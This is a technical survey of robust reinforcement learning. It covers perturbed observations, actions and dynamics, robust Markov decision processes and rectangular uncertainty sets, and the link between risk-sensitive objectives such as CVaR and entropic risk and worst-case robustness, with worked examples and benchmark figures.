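# Robust Reinforcement Learning against Perturbed States, Actions and Dynamics

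## What can be perturbed, and how robustness is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to train robot controllers and programs that play video games. They usually train the agent in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, but the finished agent has to work with sensors that have errors, motors that wear out and floors more slippery than the simulated one. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train agents that perform well despite such differences, including those an attacker chooses.

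A walking robot that learned its gait in simulation can fall in the real world if a tilt sensor reads two degrees too high, a motor delivers only 80% of the commanded torque, or someone straps a load to the robot's back. These disturbances enter the system at different points, and one of them needs different mathematics from the other two.

### The Markov decision process

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, and a distribution over starting states. For the robot, the state is its joint angles and speeds, the action is a set of motor torques, and the reward increases with forward speed. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state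 depend only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward, and it satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the value into the next reward and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

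$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

One of Grand-Clément's examples has three states (start, good and bad) and can be solved by hand. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to the bad one, and action 2 swaps these probabilities. Both the good and bad states lead back to the start. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. If a policy reaches the good state with probability $q$ at each attempt, the Bellman equation gives $V(\text{start})=\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.8$, this value is 3.79 for action 1 and 0.95 for action 2.

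A robot has far too many states for this algebra, so deep reinforcement learning puts neural networks in place of the tables. Three algorithms recur in the robustness literature:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learns a score $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and picks the action with the highest score. It suits tasks with a short list of actions, such as joystick moves.
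- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to output a single continuous action, and steers it toward actions that a second network scores highly.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns a probability distribution over actions from batches of fresh experience. It clips its training objective to discourage large changes of policy in one update; Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the clipping as a replacement for an explicit limit on the size of the update.

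### Where a perturbation enters

At each step the agent receives an observation, the policy picks an action, the machine executes it, and the world moves to a new state. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust algorithms, write each kind of error as a distribution inserted into this loop:

- Observation: the agent sees $\tilde o \sim O(\cdot|s)$ in place of the true state $s$, and acts on it. This is the biased tilt sensor.
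- Action: the policy asks for $a$, but the machine executes $\tilde a \sim A(\cdot|s,a)$. This is the weak motor.
- Dynamics: the next state comes from $P_\theta(\cdot|s,\tilde a)$, with physical parameters $\theta$ that differ from those of the nominal model, meaning the model assumed to be correct when no error is allowed for. This is the heavier load.

(Their benchmark also covers corrupted rewards, delays and changes of scenery.)

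An altered action is a special case of altered dynamics. An agent that asks for $a$ in state $s$ ends up in $s'$ with probability

$$\tilde P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{\tilde a}A(\tilde a|s,a)\,P(s'|s,\tilde a),$$

which is simply another transition model. In the three-state example, suppose a fault swaps the two actions one time in ten. Action 1 then reaches the good state with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and action 2 with probability 0.26. A healthy agent in a world with $p=0.74$ would face exactly the same odds. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, prove the general version: an agent that loses control to an adversary with probability $\alpha$ is solving an MDP with uncertain dynamics and rewards, in which each possible model mixes the nominal one, at weight $1-\alpha$, with what the adversary's policy would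 produce. They also note a resemblance in the other direction, since a heavier robot behaves much like one with a force pushing against its motion.

Altered actions can reproduce only some of the effects of altered dynamics. For example, ice under a walking robot's feet can produce motions that no choice of torques would produce on firm ground. This may be one reason why, in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), all the agents tested, both standard and robust, withstood disturbed actions fairly well but were more susceptible to disturbed dynamics and observations.

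A false observation does not fit this scheme, because it leaves the physics intact and deprives the agent of knowledge about which state it is in. If the robot leans three degrees and the sensor reads five, gravity still acts on the three-degree lean. When two true states produce the same reading, the policy has to treat them alike, and no change to $P$ restores the distinction. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) make the contrast exact by holding fixed the adversary, which chooses perturbations to lower the agent's return. If the fixed adversary applies forces, the agent still faces an ordinary MDP, but if it falsifies observations, in what they call a state-adversarial MDP, the agent faces a partially observable one, where the best policy generally depends on past observations and actions.

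One demonstration uses a grid of cells and no neural network, so poor approximation cannot explain the agent's failures. Without an adversary, an agent with an optimal policy walks straight to its goal. An adversary that may report a neighboring cell in place of the true one repeatedly drives the agent into a trap. A policy with a small memory, computed against this adversary, removes almost all of the damage.

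*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas a change in dynamics acts on the next state directly. A policy that chooses the same action under every allowed false observation is therefore immune to them, but no comparable defence works against a change in dynamics.

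### The worst case and the average case

Most of the field shares one objective. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, state it once and then substitute observations, actions or transitions for the uncertain quantity $u$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ J(\pi,u)$$

Here $J(\pi,u)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under perturbation $u$, and $\mathcal U$ contains every perturbation the designer wants to allow for (when $u$ is a transition model, $\mathcal U$ is the uncertainty set). The formula selects the policy with the highest return under its worst allowed perturbation. Average-case robustness replaces the minimum with an expectation over some distribution of perturbations, so a policy can score well despite a few bad outcomes if the others make up for them.

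The average-case and max-min objectives can favor different policies, even in the three-state example. Suppose that $p$ is fixed but unknown, and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Always choosing action 1 gives a return of 2.61 on average but only 1.42 in the worst case. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, so its return is always 2.37. Action 1 is therefore better under the average-case objective, while the coin is the best policy under the max-min objective among those that use only the current state. If $p$ turns out to be 0.8, however, the coin's return is more than a third below the best available. Schott and colleagues warn that when the set of perturbations is extremely large, the max-min policy similarly degenerates into one that gives every action equal probability.

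How much the worst case matters depends on where the errors come from. Xu and colleagues list sensor errors, motor noise, limited power, outright failures, and the gap between simulator and reality as natural causes. An attacker instead chooses errors to harm the agent, and these do much more damage than natural errors of the same size. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added errors to the observations of a simulated two-legged walker that normally scored 4,620. Its score fell to 4,480 with random errors and to 914 with errors chosen within the same limit.

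Xu and colleagues observe that many methods use an adversary to model natural errors. An agent that withstands the worst error of a given size also withstands any accidental error of that size. But the agent may perform worse because it guards against coordinated errors that no faulty sensor would produce.

### Threat models and budgets

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the adversary may change, by how much, and what it knows about the agent. White-box attacks use the weights of the agent's network to compute the most harmful error. The learned attack in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues requires only running the agent and observing the rewards. Chen and colleagues distinguish random, adversarial and "parametric" errors. Parametric errors apply a set offset or scale, like a motor stuck at 80%. They evaluate 273 such configurations.

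For observations, "by how much" is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The adversary may report any $\hat s$ with

$$\lVert \hat s - s\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\hat s_i-s_i|\le\varepsilon,$$

so every coordinate may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, all of them at once, and again at every step. In robot tasks the bound applies to normalized coordinates, which lets one number serve for angles and speeds alike.

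The size of the budget matters for training as much as for testing. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that perturbations compound along a trajectory, unlike errors in classifying single images. An attack that is too strong makes the task unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing, while a weak one teaches little robustness.

### The test beds

Most of the measurements come from locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and from Atari video games. In the MuJoCo tasks, a jointed body earns reward mainly for moving forward. The smallest of these tasks, Hopper, has 11 state coordinates and 3 action coordinates, according to *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), another benchmark of perturbed tasks. In the Atari games, the agent plays from the pixels of the screen, and a budget of 1/255 lets the adversary change each pixel by one brightness level out of 256.

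The figures below are for agents with no defense, trained with PPO on the MuJoCo tasks and with DQN on the games. The Humanoid and game figures come from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from the 2021 paper.

| Task | Agent controls | State coordinates | Budget ε | Nominal return | Lowest attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 636 |
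| Walker2d | two legs | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | two-legged runner | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Ant | four legs | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Humanoid | human-like body | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 |
| Pong | paddle | screen image | 1/255 | 21 | −21 |
| Freeway | road-crossing chicken | screen image | 1/255 | 34 | 0 |
| BankHeist | getaway car | screen image | 1/255 | 1,308 | 56 |

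Nominal return is the total reward that an agent collects when nothing is perturbed; many papers call it natural reward. Attacked return is the total it collects while an adversary applies perturbations. Reward scales differ between tasks, so returns can be compared only within a row. Pong scores range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best). The negative returns on Ant and HalfCheetah come from agents that the attack caused to run backward.

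### Reading the numbers

An agent's true worst-case score is the minimum over all permitted adversaries. Nobody can search them all, so researchers try a number of attacks and report the lowest score, which is only an upper bound on the true worst case. How hard they search greatly affects the result. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that an undefended Ant agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) scored 6,583 unperturbed. Under one type of learned attack, it scored −725 when the attacker was trained with PPO and −1,953 when the attacker was trained with SAC. Andam and colleagues therefore ran 2,328 attackers against each method on each of three MuJoCo tasks, compared with the 30, 50 or 216 they count in earlier work. Each set of 2,328 attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours.

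Robustness also depends on luck in training. Running the same code twice, with different random starting weights and different random experience, yields two different agents, and one may be much easier to break than the other. A "±" after a return in these papers often describes only how much one trained agent's return varies from episode to episode, commonly over 50 episodes, and not how much the return would vary if the agent were retrained. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 11 agents per setting for their DDPG results in 2020 and 21 per setting in 2021, attacked all of them, and reported the agent with the median attacked return, which a single lucky run cannot change much.

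Andam and colleagues instead search over training settings, discard agents that do badly under a preliminary attack, and report the best remaining agent. They score it by the interquartile mean, the average over the middle half of its episodes, to exclude outliers. This procedure measures how well a method can do after a long search, so its scores should be higher than a median over ordinary training runs, even if the two methods being compared are equally good.

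## Robust Markov decision processes: planning for the worst transition model

A robust Markov decision process applies the max-min objective to the transition probabilities. The designer knows only that they lie in an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. The set usually surrounds a nominal model $\hat P$, such as the frequencies in a table of past transitions. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973, but most later work builds on two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. According to *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024), these papers showed that a version of the Bellman equation solves the problem under one assumption about the shape of $\mathcal P$.

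### Why the general problem is hard

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never randomizes. With an uncertainty set, both properties can fail. In the three-state example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $p$ either 0 or 1, the best policy without memory chooses its action by a coin toss at every visit to the start, for a return of 2.37. A policy with memory can toss the coin only on the first visit, then keep the same action if it led to the good state and switch if it didn't. Its return is 4.29 for either value of $p$, out of a possible 4.74. If $p$ can also be 0.5, memory no longer helps in the worst case, because the two actions are equally good at $p=0.5$.

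Even evaluating a fixed policy can be intractable. Computing its worst-case return is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Grand-Clément proves this using one of these problems, the Hamiltonian cycle problem of deciding whether a round trip through $n$ cities linked by one-way roads can visit every city exactly once. Each city is a state, the home city gives a reward of 1, and the agent has no choices. The adversary tries to keep the agent away from home as long as possible by setting the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads into each city must sum to 1, as must those on the roads out, so the average trip home takes at most $n$ steps. The worst-case return is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if the round trip exists and higher otherwise, so computing it would solve the cycle problem.

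The difficulty comes from the constraint on incoming roads, which ties the adversary's choice in one city to its choices in all the others. If the adversary could choose each city's outgoing probabilities separately, it would face an ordinary planning problem.

### Rectangular sets

Rectangularity is the assumption that the adversary can pick the transition probabilities out of each state independently of the other states. A set of transition models with this property is called state-rectangular. It is state-action-rectangular if the adversary can also pick the probabilities separately for each action. The 2005 papers used the stricter state-action form, and Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem extended the theory to state-rectangular sets in 2013.

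Once the agent's policy is fixed, a rectangular adversary is solving an MDP of its own. It has the same states, its "action" in state $s$ is a choice from the set $\mathcal P_s$ of allowed transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Putting the agent's choice back in gives the robust Bellman operator, which turns one estimate $v$ of the state values into another:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right]$$

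If two estimates differ by at most $d$ in every state, then after one application of $T$ they differ by at most $\gamma d$, because $T$ multiplies future values by $\gamma$ and neither the maximum nor the minimum can widen the gap. Applying $T$ repeatedly therefore converges to a single fixed point $v^*$.

Grand-Clément shows that $T$ contracts for any compact uncertainty set, although papers often attribute the contraction to rectangularity. Rectangularity instead ensures that the fixed point $v^*$ is the true worst-case value. The operator takes a separate minimum in each state, so its result is a true worst case only if one model in $\mathcal P$ can be the worst in every state at once. If $\mathcal P$ is not rectangular, $v^*$ is the worst-case value over a larger rectangular set that contains $\mathcal P$, so it can be too pessimistic.

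The two forms of rectangularity can recommend different policies. Let $p$ in the three-state example again lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8.

- State-rectangular: a single $p$ governs both actions, so the coin is best, as before, with a return of 2.37.
- State-action-rectangular: the adversary may use $p=0.3$ for action 1 and $p=0.8$ for action 2. The actions then reach the good state with probabilities 0.3 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The best policy always takes action 1, for a return of 1.42, while the coin earns 1.18.

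Under state-action rectangularity the agent never needs to randomize, since the worst model for an action is the same however often the agent takes it. Under state rectangularity, an agent that commits to one action lets the adversary choose the $p$ that hurts that action most, and mixing prevents this. Grand-Clément bounds how much mixing is necessary: the number of actions need not exceed the dimension of $\mathcal P_s$ plus one, which is two here, because only one number is uncertain. (State-rectangular sets must also be convex for a policy without memory to be optimal, and the set containing only $p=0$ and $p=1$ is not.)

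In *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023) derived the form of the random policies when a norm limits how much the transition probabilities out of each state can change. The agent discards every action whose value falls below a threshold. It chooses among the rest with equal probability if the limit is on the sum of absolute changes (the L1 norm), and in proportion to how far each action's value exceeds the threshold if the limit is on the square root of the sum of squared changes (the L2 norm).

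### Robust value iteration

With a state-action-rectangular set, the fixed point satisfies a simpler equation, in which $\mathcal P_{sa}$ is the set of allowed next-state distributions for action $a$ in state $s$:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Robust value iteration solves it as follows:

1. Start with any values, for example 0 in every state.
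2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal P_{sa}$ with the lowest expected sum of reward and discounted next value.
3. Set the new value of each state to the highest of these sums over its actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than $\delta(1-\gamma)$. Every value is then within $\delta$ of $v^*$.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest sum. The worst-case value of this policy is within $2\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible.

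If $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.01$ and the first sweep changes no value by more than 1, Grand-Clément's bound guarantees that 70 sweeps are enough, and the policy is within 0.18 of the optimum.

Only step 2 differs from ordinary value iteration. This step is easy to compute when the set limits total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Total variation is also the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary moves up to 0.2 of probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one.

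Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0, while a safe action yields 8 for certain. Under the nominal model, the risky action is worth 9. The adversary can lower its success probability to 0.7, so its worst-case value is 7 (which is also the average over the worst third of outcomes under the nominal model, a conditional value at risk). The robust policy therefore takes the safe action. Compared with the risky action, this loses 1 in expectation if the nominal model is right and gains 1 if the true success probability is 0.7. At a radius of 0.1, both actions have a worst-case value of 8, so the robust policy takes the risky action when the radius is smaller and the safe action when it is larger.

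Kumar and colleagues replace the search in step 2 with a penalty. For an L1 limit, the penalty is the radius times half the difference between the highest and lowest next-state values, discounted by $\gamma$. A total-variation radius of 0.2 is an L1 radius of 0.4, so the penalty in this one-step example, without discounting, is 0.4 × 10/2 = 2. Subtracting it gives 7 again. They also show that for the L1 and L2 norms, robust value iteration takes time of the same order as ordinary value iteration, even with state-rectangular sets.

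The robust policy chooses the safe action in this example only because the adversary cannot change that action's transition probabilities. If the adversary could also move 0.2 of the safe action's probability to the state worth 0, the action's worst-case value would be 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and the robust policy would take the risky action. Kumar and colleagues therefore require transitions with nominal probability zero to stay impossible.

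### Which set, and how large

Researchers mostly use four measures of how far a distribution $P$ is from the nominal $\hat P$. Each radius in the table is set so that the risky action's worst case is 7 when its nominal success probability is 0.9. The last column applies the same radii to a nominal probability of 0.99.

| Measure | Definition | Radius | Worst case, nominal 0.9 | Worst case, nominal 0.99 |
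|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum\lvert P-\hat P\rvert$ | 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $\sum P\ln(P/\hat P)$ | 0.154 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Chi-square | $\sum (P-\hat P)^2/\hat P$ | 0.444 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Wasserstein | least total of probability × distance moved | 0.2 × distance between the two states | 7.0 | 7.9 |

With a nominal success probability of 0.99, the total-variation planner still chooses the safe action, worth 8, while the KL and chi-square planners choose the risky one. KL and chi-square measure changes relative to the nominal probability, so the adversary must keep rare failures fairly rare and cannot make impossible ones possible. Total variation lets the adversary give positive probability to failures that the nominal model rules out, which is sensible if the model may have missed them.

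The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far probability moves. Shifting probability to a robot position one centimeter from the predicted one uses much less of the radius than shifting the same probability to a position one meter away. With only two outcomes, as here, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation times the distance between them. Grand-Clément studies a variant where the adversary chooses a probability distribution over transition models, within a Wasserstein ball around several estimates of the model. If a new model is drawn from this distribution at every step, independently across states, only the average model affects the return, and the problem reduces to a robust MDP with a state-rectangular set.

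When $\hat P$ is estimated from recorded transitions, confidence intervals can set the radius, making the set wider where there are fewer observations. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the policy earns at least its computed worst-case return with at least that probability. For the risky action, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a radius of 0.2 at 95% confidence after 47 trials and 0.1 after 185. If 90% of trials succeed, a robust planner therefore avoids the action until it has about 185 trials. For the guarantee to cover 1,000 such actions at once, each needs 133 trials to reach a radius of 0.2.

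Such intervals cover only sampling error. They give no radius for a load added to the robot after data collection, or for a simulator with the wrong friction. In those cases the designer has to guess or tune the radius.

### The charge of excessive caution

A rectangular adversary can be as harmful as possible in every state at once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) objects that the worst errors are very unlikely to occur in every state together. If the plausible errors form a ball around the nominal model, the smallest rectangular set containing them is like a box around the ball. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, and its share shrinks exponentially with the number of states. In high dimensions, most of the box lies toward its corners, where many estimates are badly wrong together.

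Volume is an imperfect measure of caution, because errors in states that the policy never visits do not lower its return. The loss from using a rectangular set can still be large. Suppose an agent faces the risky-or-safe choice ten times, in ten different states, and the results are added up. Under a rectangular set, the worst-case total for taking every risk is 10 × 7 = 70, so the robust policy takes the safe 80 and gives up 10 relative to the nominal 90. Now suppose that the ten shifts in probability share one limit, so that the root of the sum of their squares may not exceed 0.2. A single choice would still have a worst case of 7, but over ten choices the worst case is a shift of 0.063 in each probability, which gives a total of 83.7. This is more than the safe 80, so the robust policy now takes the risks.

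This reply assumes that the errors are largely unrelated. If a simulator has too much friction everywhere, all ten probabilities can be off by 0.2 at once. The ball would exclude this case, in which 70 is the right figure.

Coupled sets also make computation harder. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that only rectangular sets have a Bellman-type equation that gives the correct worst case whatever the rewards are. Using a coupled set therefore means either restricting the rewards or doing without such an equation.

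One proposal restricts the rewards. In a factor model (an "r-rectangular" set), every next-state distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, and the adversary varies only those. The behavior of ice, for example, could be one factor shared by every state in which the robot stands partly on ice. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the Bellman equation works for these sets. However, Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the answer is then the same as for the rectangular set around the factor model, so the policy is no less cautious. If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. (Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding that proof.)

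The 2025 paper by Kumar and colleagues keeps the ball and gives up the Bellman equation. It points out that the older hardness proof needs sets with many flat sides, which a ball does not have. This removes the known obstacle without showing that the problem is easy, and the paper itself calls it only "potentially tractable". Its method rests on two observations. First, the ball is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the limit $\beta$ among the state-action pairs. Second, the worst model in each of those sets has the form

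$$P=\hat P-b\,k^{\top}.$$

The vector $k$ is a single direction of change, from valuable next states toward poor ones, and $b$ gives the strength of that change for each state and action. With 100 states and 10 actions, the adversary chooses 1,100 numbers instead of 100,000.

This procedure evaluates a given policy. Improving the policy takes gradient steps, each of which needs a new evaluation, and the existing bound on the number of steps grows as $1/\delta^4$, where $\delta$ is the tolerance. The derivation also assumes the ball is small enough that no probability in it becomes negative. If the nominal model gives some transitions zero probability, no ball of positive size meets this condition unless a further constraint keeps those probabilities at zero.

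### Learning a robust policy from data

Planning requires a table for $\hat P$, which a robot with continuous joint angles does not have. A learning agent has only samples from the nominal environment, but it must optimize for the worst nearby model. The transitions that matter most in the worst case may rarely occur in training.

Most theoretical work has assumed generous access to data. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) lists three such assumptions: a simulator that can produce samples from any chosen state and action, a large recorded dataset that covers all the relevant situations, or a mixture of recorded data and fresh experience. Earlier theory for large state spaces also tended to require linear transition models or small discount factors. The paper's algorithm learns only from episodes in the nominal environment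 and can represent values with general function classes, such as neural networks.

The algorithm relies on an identity that turns the search over distributions into a search over two numbers. Total variation, KL and chi-square all have the form $D_\phi(P,\hat P)=\sum \hat P\,\phi(P/\hat P)$ for some convex function $\phi$. For a radius $\rho$,

$$\min_{D_\phi(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V]=\sup_{\eta>0,\,\nu}\left\{\nu-\eta\rho-\eta\,\mathbb E_{\hat P}\left[\phi^*\!\left(\frac{\nu-V(s')}{\eta}\right)\right]\right\},$$

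where $\phi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\phi$. The right-hand side contains an expectation under $\hat P$ only, so samples from the nominal environment can estimate it. One function approximator learns the values, and a second learns $\eta$ and $\nu$ for all states and actions together. Before each episode, the agent picks the most optimistic value function still consistent with its data and follows the corresponding policy. The new data then rule out some of the remaining candidates.

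For total variation, the number of environment steps that suffices for a policy within $\delta$ of the best worst-case return is of order

$$\frac{H^5\,\min\{H,1/\rho\}^2\,d\,\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)}{\delta^2},$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. Here $H$ is the episode length, and $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ are the two function classes. The quantity $d$, the "robust Bellman–Eluder dimension", measures roughly how many distinct kinds of error the candidate value functions can make on the states that the agent visits. The number of states does not appear.

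A larger radius lowers the bound because the adversary makes the distant future count for less. With $H=100$, raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.2 reduces the bound by a factor of 400. The bound is still far too loose to predict training times, since $H^5$ alone is ten billion at this horizon. For finite tables with $S$ states and $A$ actions, it exceeds the best lower bound by a factor of $H^2\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,SA$.

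The paper's bound for KL sets is hard to accept as printed. It is proportional to $\rho^2$, so it falls to zero as the radius $\rho$ does, but at zero radius the task is ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs data. For small radii, it is also smaller than a lower bound that the paper cites from earlier work.

Ghosh and colleagues need neither recorded data nor a simulator that can start anywhere, but they make three other assumptions. Applying the robust Bellman operator to any function in the value class must give another function in that class. The second class must be able to approximate the best $\eta$ and $\nu$. Finally, the adversary may use only transitions that the nominal environment can produce, so the coverage requirement now applies to the training environment. KL and chi-square sets satisfy this last condition automatically, while total variation sets need an extra assumption.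 Without this condition, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially, because an agent that never slips in training cannot learn what follows a slip.

Their experiments use CartPole, a small task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it for up to 500 steps. They trained the agents in the nominal environment with three random seeds. When they changed the pole's length to between 25% and 200% of the original, the robust agent kept a return near 500, while the best non-robust baseline ranged from about 330 to 480. When they made the pushing force 40% to 80% weaker, the robust agent's return was between about 150 and 400, and DQN's stayed below about 260.

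Two features of the experiment limit how well it tests the theory. The agent explores by sometimes taking random actions instead of using the optimistic selection that the proof analyzes. The researchers also used a larger radius for random actions (0.6) than for changes of force and length (0.5), and they tuned a second setting by performance, which probably somewhat overstates the robust agent's performance.

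## Risk-sensitive and entropy-regularized objectives as implicit robustness

The designer of a robust MDP has to specify an uncertainty set. Some simpler objectives contain neither an uncertainty set nor an adversary, yet an agent that maximizes them also maximizes a worst-case return or a lower bound on one. Risk-sensitive objectives do this by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, and entropy-regularized objectives do it by rewarding the agent for keeping its actions random.

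### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk at level $\alpha$, or $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary expectation, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Two formulas give the CVaR of a random return $X$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_z\left\{z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[(z-X)^+\right]\right\}=\min_{0\le\xi\le 1/\alpha,\ \mathbb E[\xi]=1}\mathbb E[\xi X]$$

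In the first, $(z-X)^+$ is the amount by which the return $X$ falls short of a threshold $z$. The second, called the dual, contains an adversary that multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor $\xi$ of at most $1/\alpha$, subject to the new probabilities summing to 1. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes $1/\alpha$ as a perturbation budget.

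The risky action from the previous section yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. When $\alpha$ is one third, the adversary triples the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.3, which leaves an expected return of 7. The safe action always yields 8, so its CVaR is 8 and the agent prefers it.

A total-variation radius of 0.2 also gave 7, but only because the nominal success probability was 0.9. At 0.99, CVaR is 9.7 and the total-variation value is 7.9, because CVaR, like the KL and chi-square sets, limits changes relative to the nominal probability.

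### A budget for the whole trajectory or for each step

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, carried this equivalence over to sequences of decisions. Their adversary multiplies the probability of the transition at step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$, and the product of these factors along any trajectory may not exceed a budget $\eta$:

$$\delta_1(s_1|s_0)\,\delta_2(s_2|s_1)\cdots\delta_T(s_T|s_{T-1})\le\eta$$

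For a fixed policy, the lowest expected return that this adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total return at level $1/\eta$. An agent whose worst third of episodes averages 500 in the nominal environment therefore averages at least 500 under any model error with a budget of 3. Grand-Clément adds that the adversary's factors must in general depend on the whole history. For example, if the agent takes ten risks in a row, the worst adversary has to track how many have failed so far.

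Nested CVaR instead renews the budget at every step. It works backward from the end, applying the risk measure to each reward plus the value of the next state. Grand-Clément shows that this is a robust MDP with a state-action-rectangular set, in which each next-state probability can be up to $1/\alpha$ times its nominal value. Suppose ten failures in a row have a nominal probability of one in ten billion. A budget of 3 can triple that probability if it is shared across the steps, or multiply it by $3^{10}=59{,}049$ if it is renewed at each step.

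The table compares the two budgets at $\alpha=1/3$ for an agent that takes every risk and adds up the results.

| Number of choices | All safe | All risky, expected | All risky, budget renewed each step | All risky, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 79.5 |
| 20 | 160 | 180 | 140 | 164.6 |

Taking every risk always looks worse than playing safe if the budget is renewed for each choice. But it becomes the better plan when 20 choices share one budget, because most of the risks succeed even in the worst third of episodes.

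### Entropic risk

The entropic risk measure replaces the hard budget with a price. For a risk parameter $\lambda>0$,

$$\text{ERM}_\lambda(X)=-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\left[e^{-\lambda X}\right]=\min_{P}\left\{\mathbb E_{P}[X]+\frac1\lambda\,\text{KL}(P,\hat P)\right\}$$

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) traces the use of the entropic risk measure in MDPs to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. For small $\lambda$, this measure is approximately the mean return minus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. In the dual form, an adversary may choose any distribution $P$ to minimize the expected return plus a penalty, which is the KL divergence of $P$ from the nominal distribution $\hat P$, divided by $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ therefore reduces the penalty for deviating from the nominal model.

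At $\lambda=0.1$, the adversary does best by lowering the risky action's success probability to 0.77. The expected return is then 7.68 and the penalty 0.73, for a total of 8.41, so the agent takes the risk. At $\lambda=0.2$, the adversary lowers the probability to 0.55, the total is 7.53, and the agent plays safe. The agent switches at about $\lambda=0.15$. With the mean-variance approximation, the agent would still take the risk at $\lambda=0.2$, because the approximate value is 8.1.

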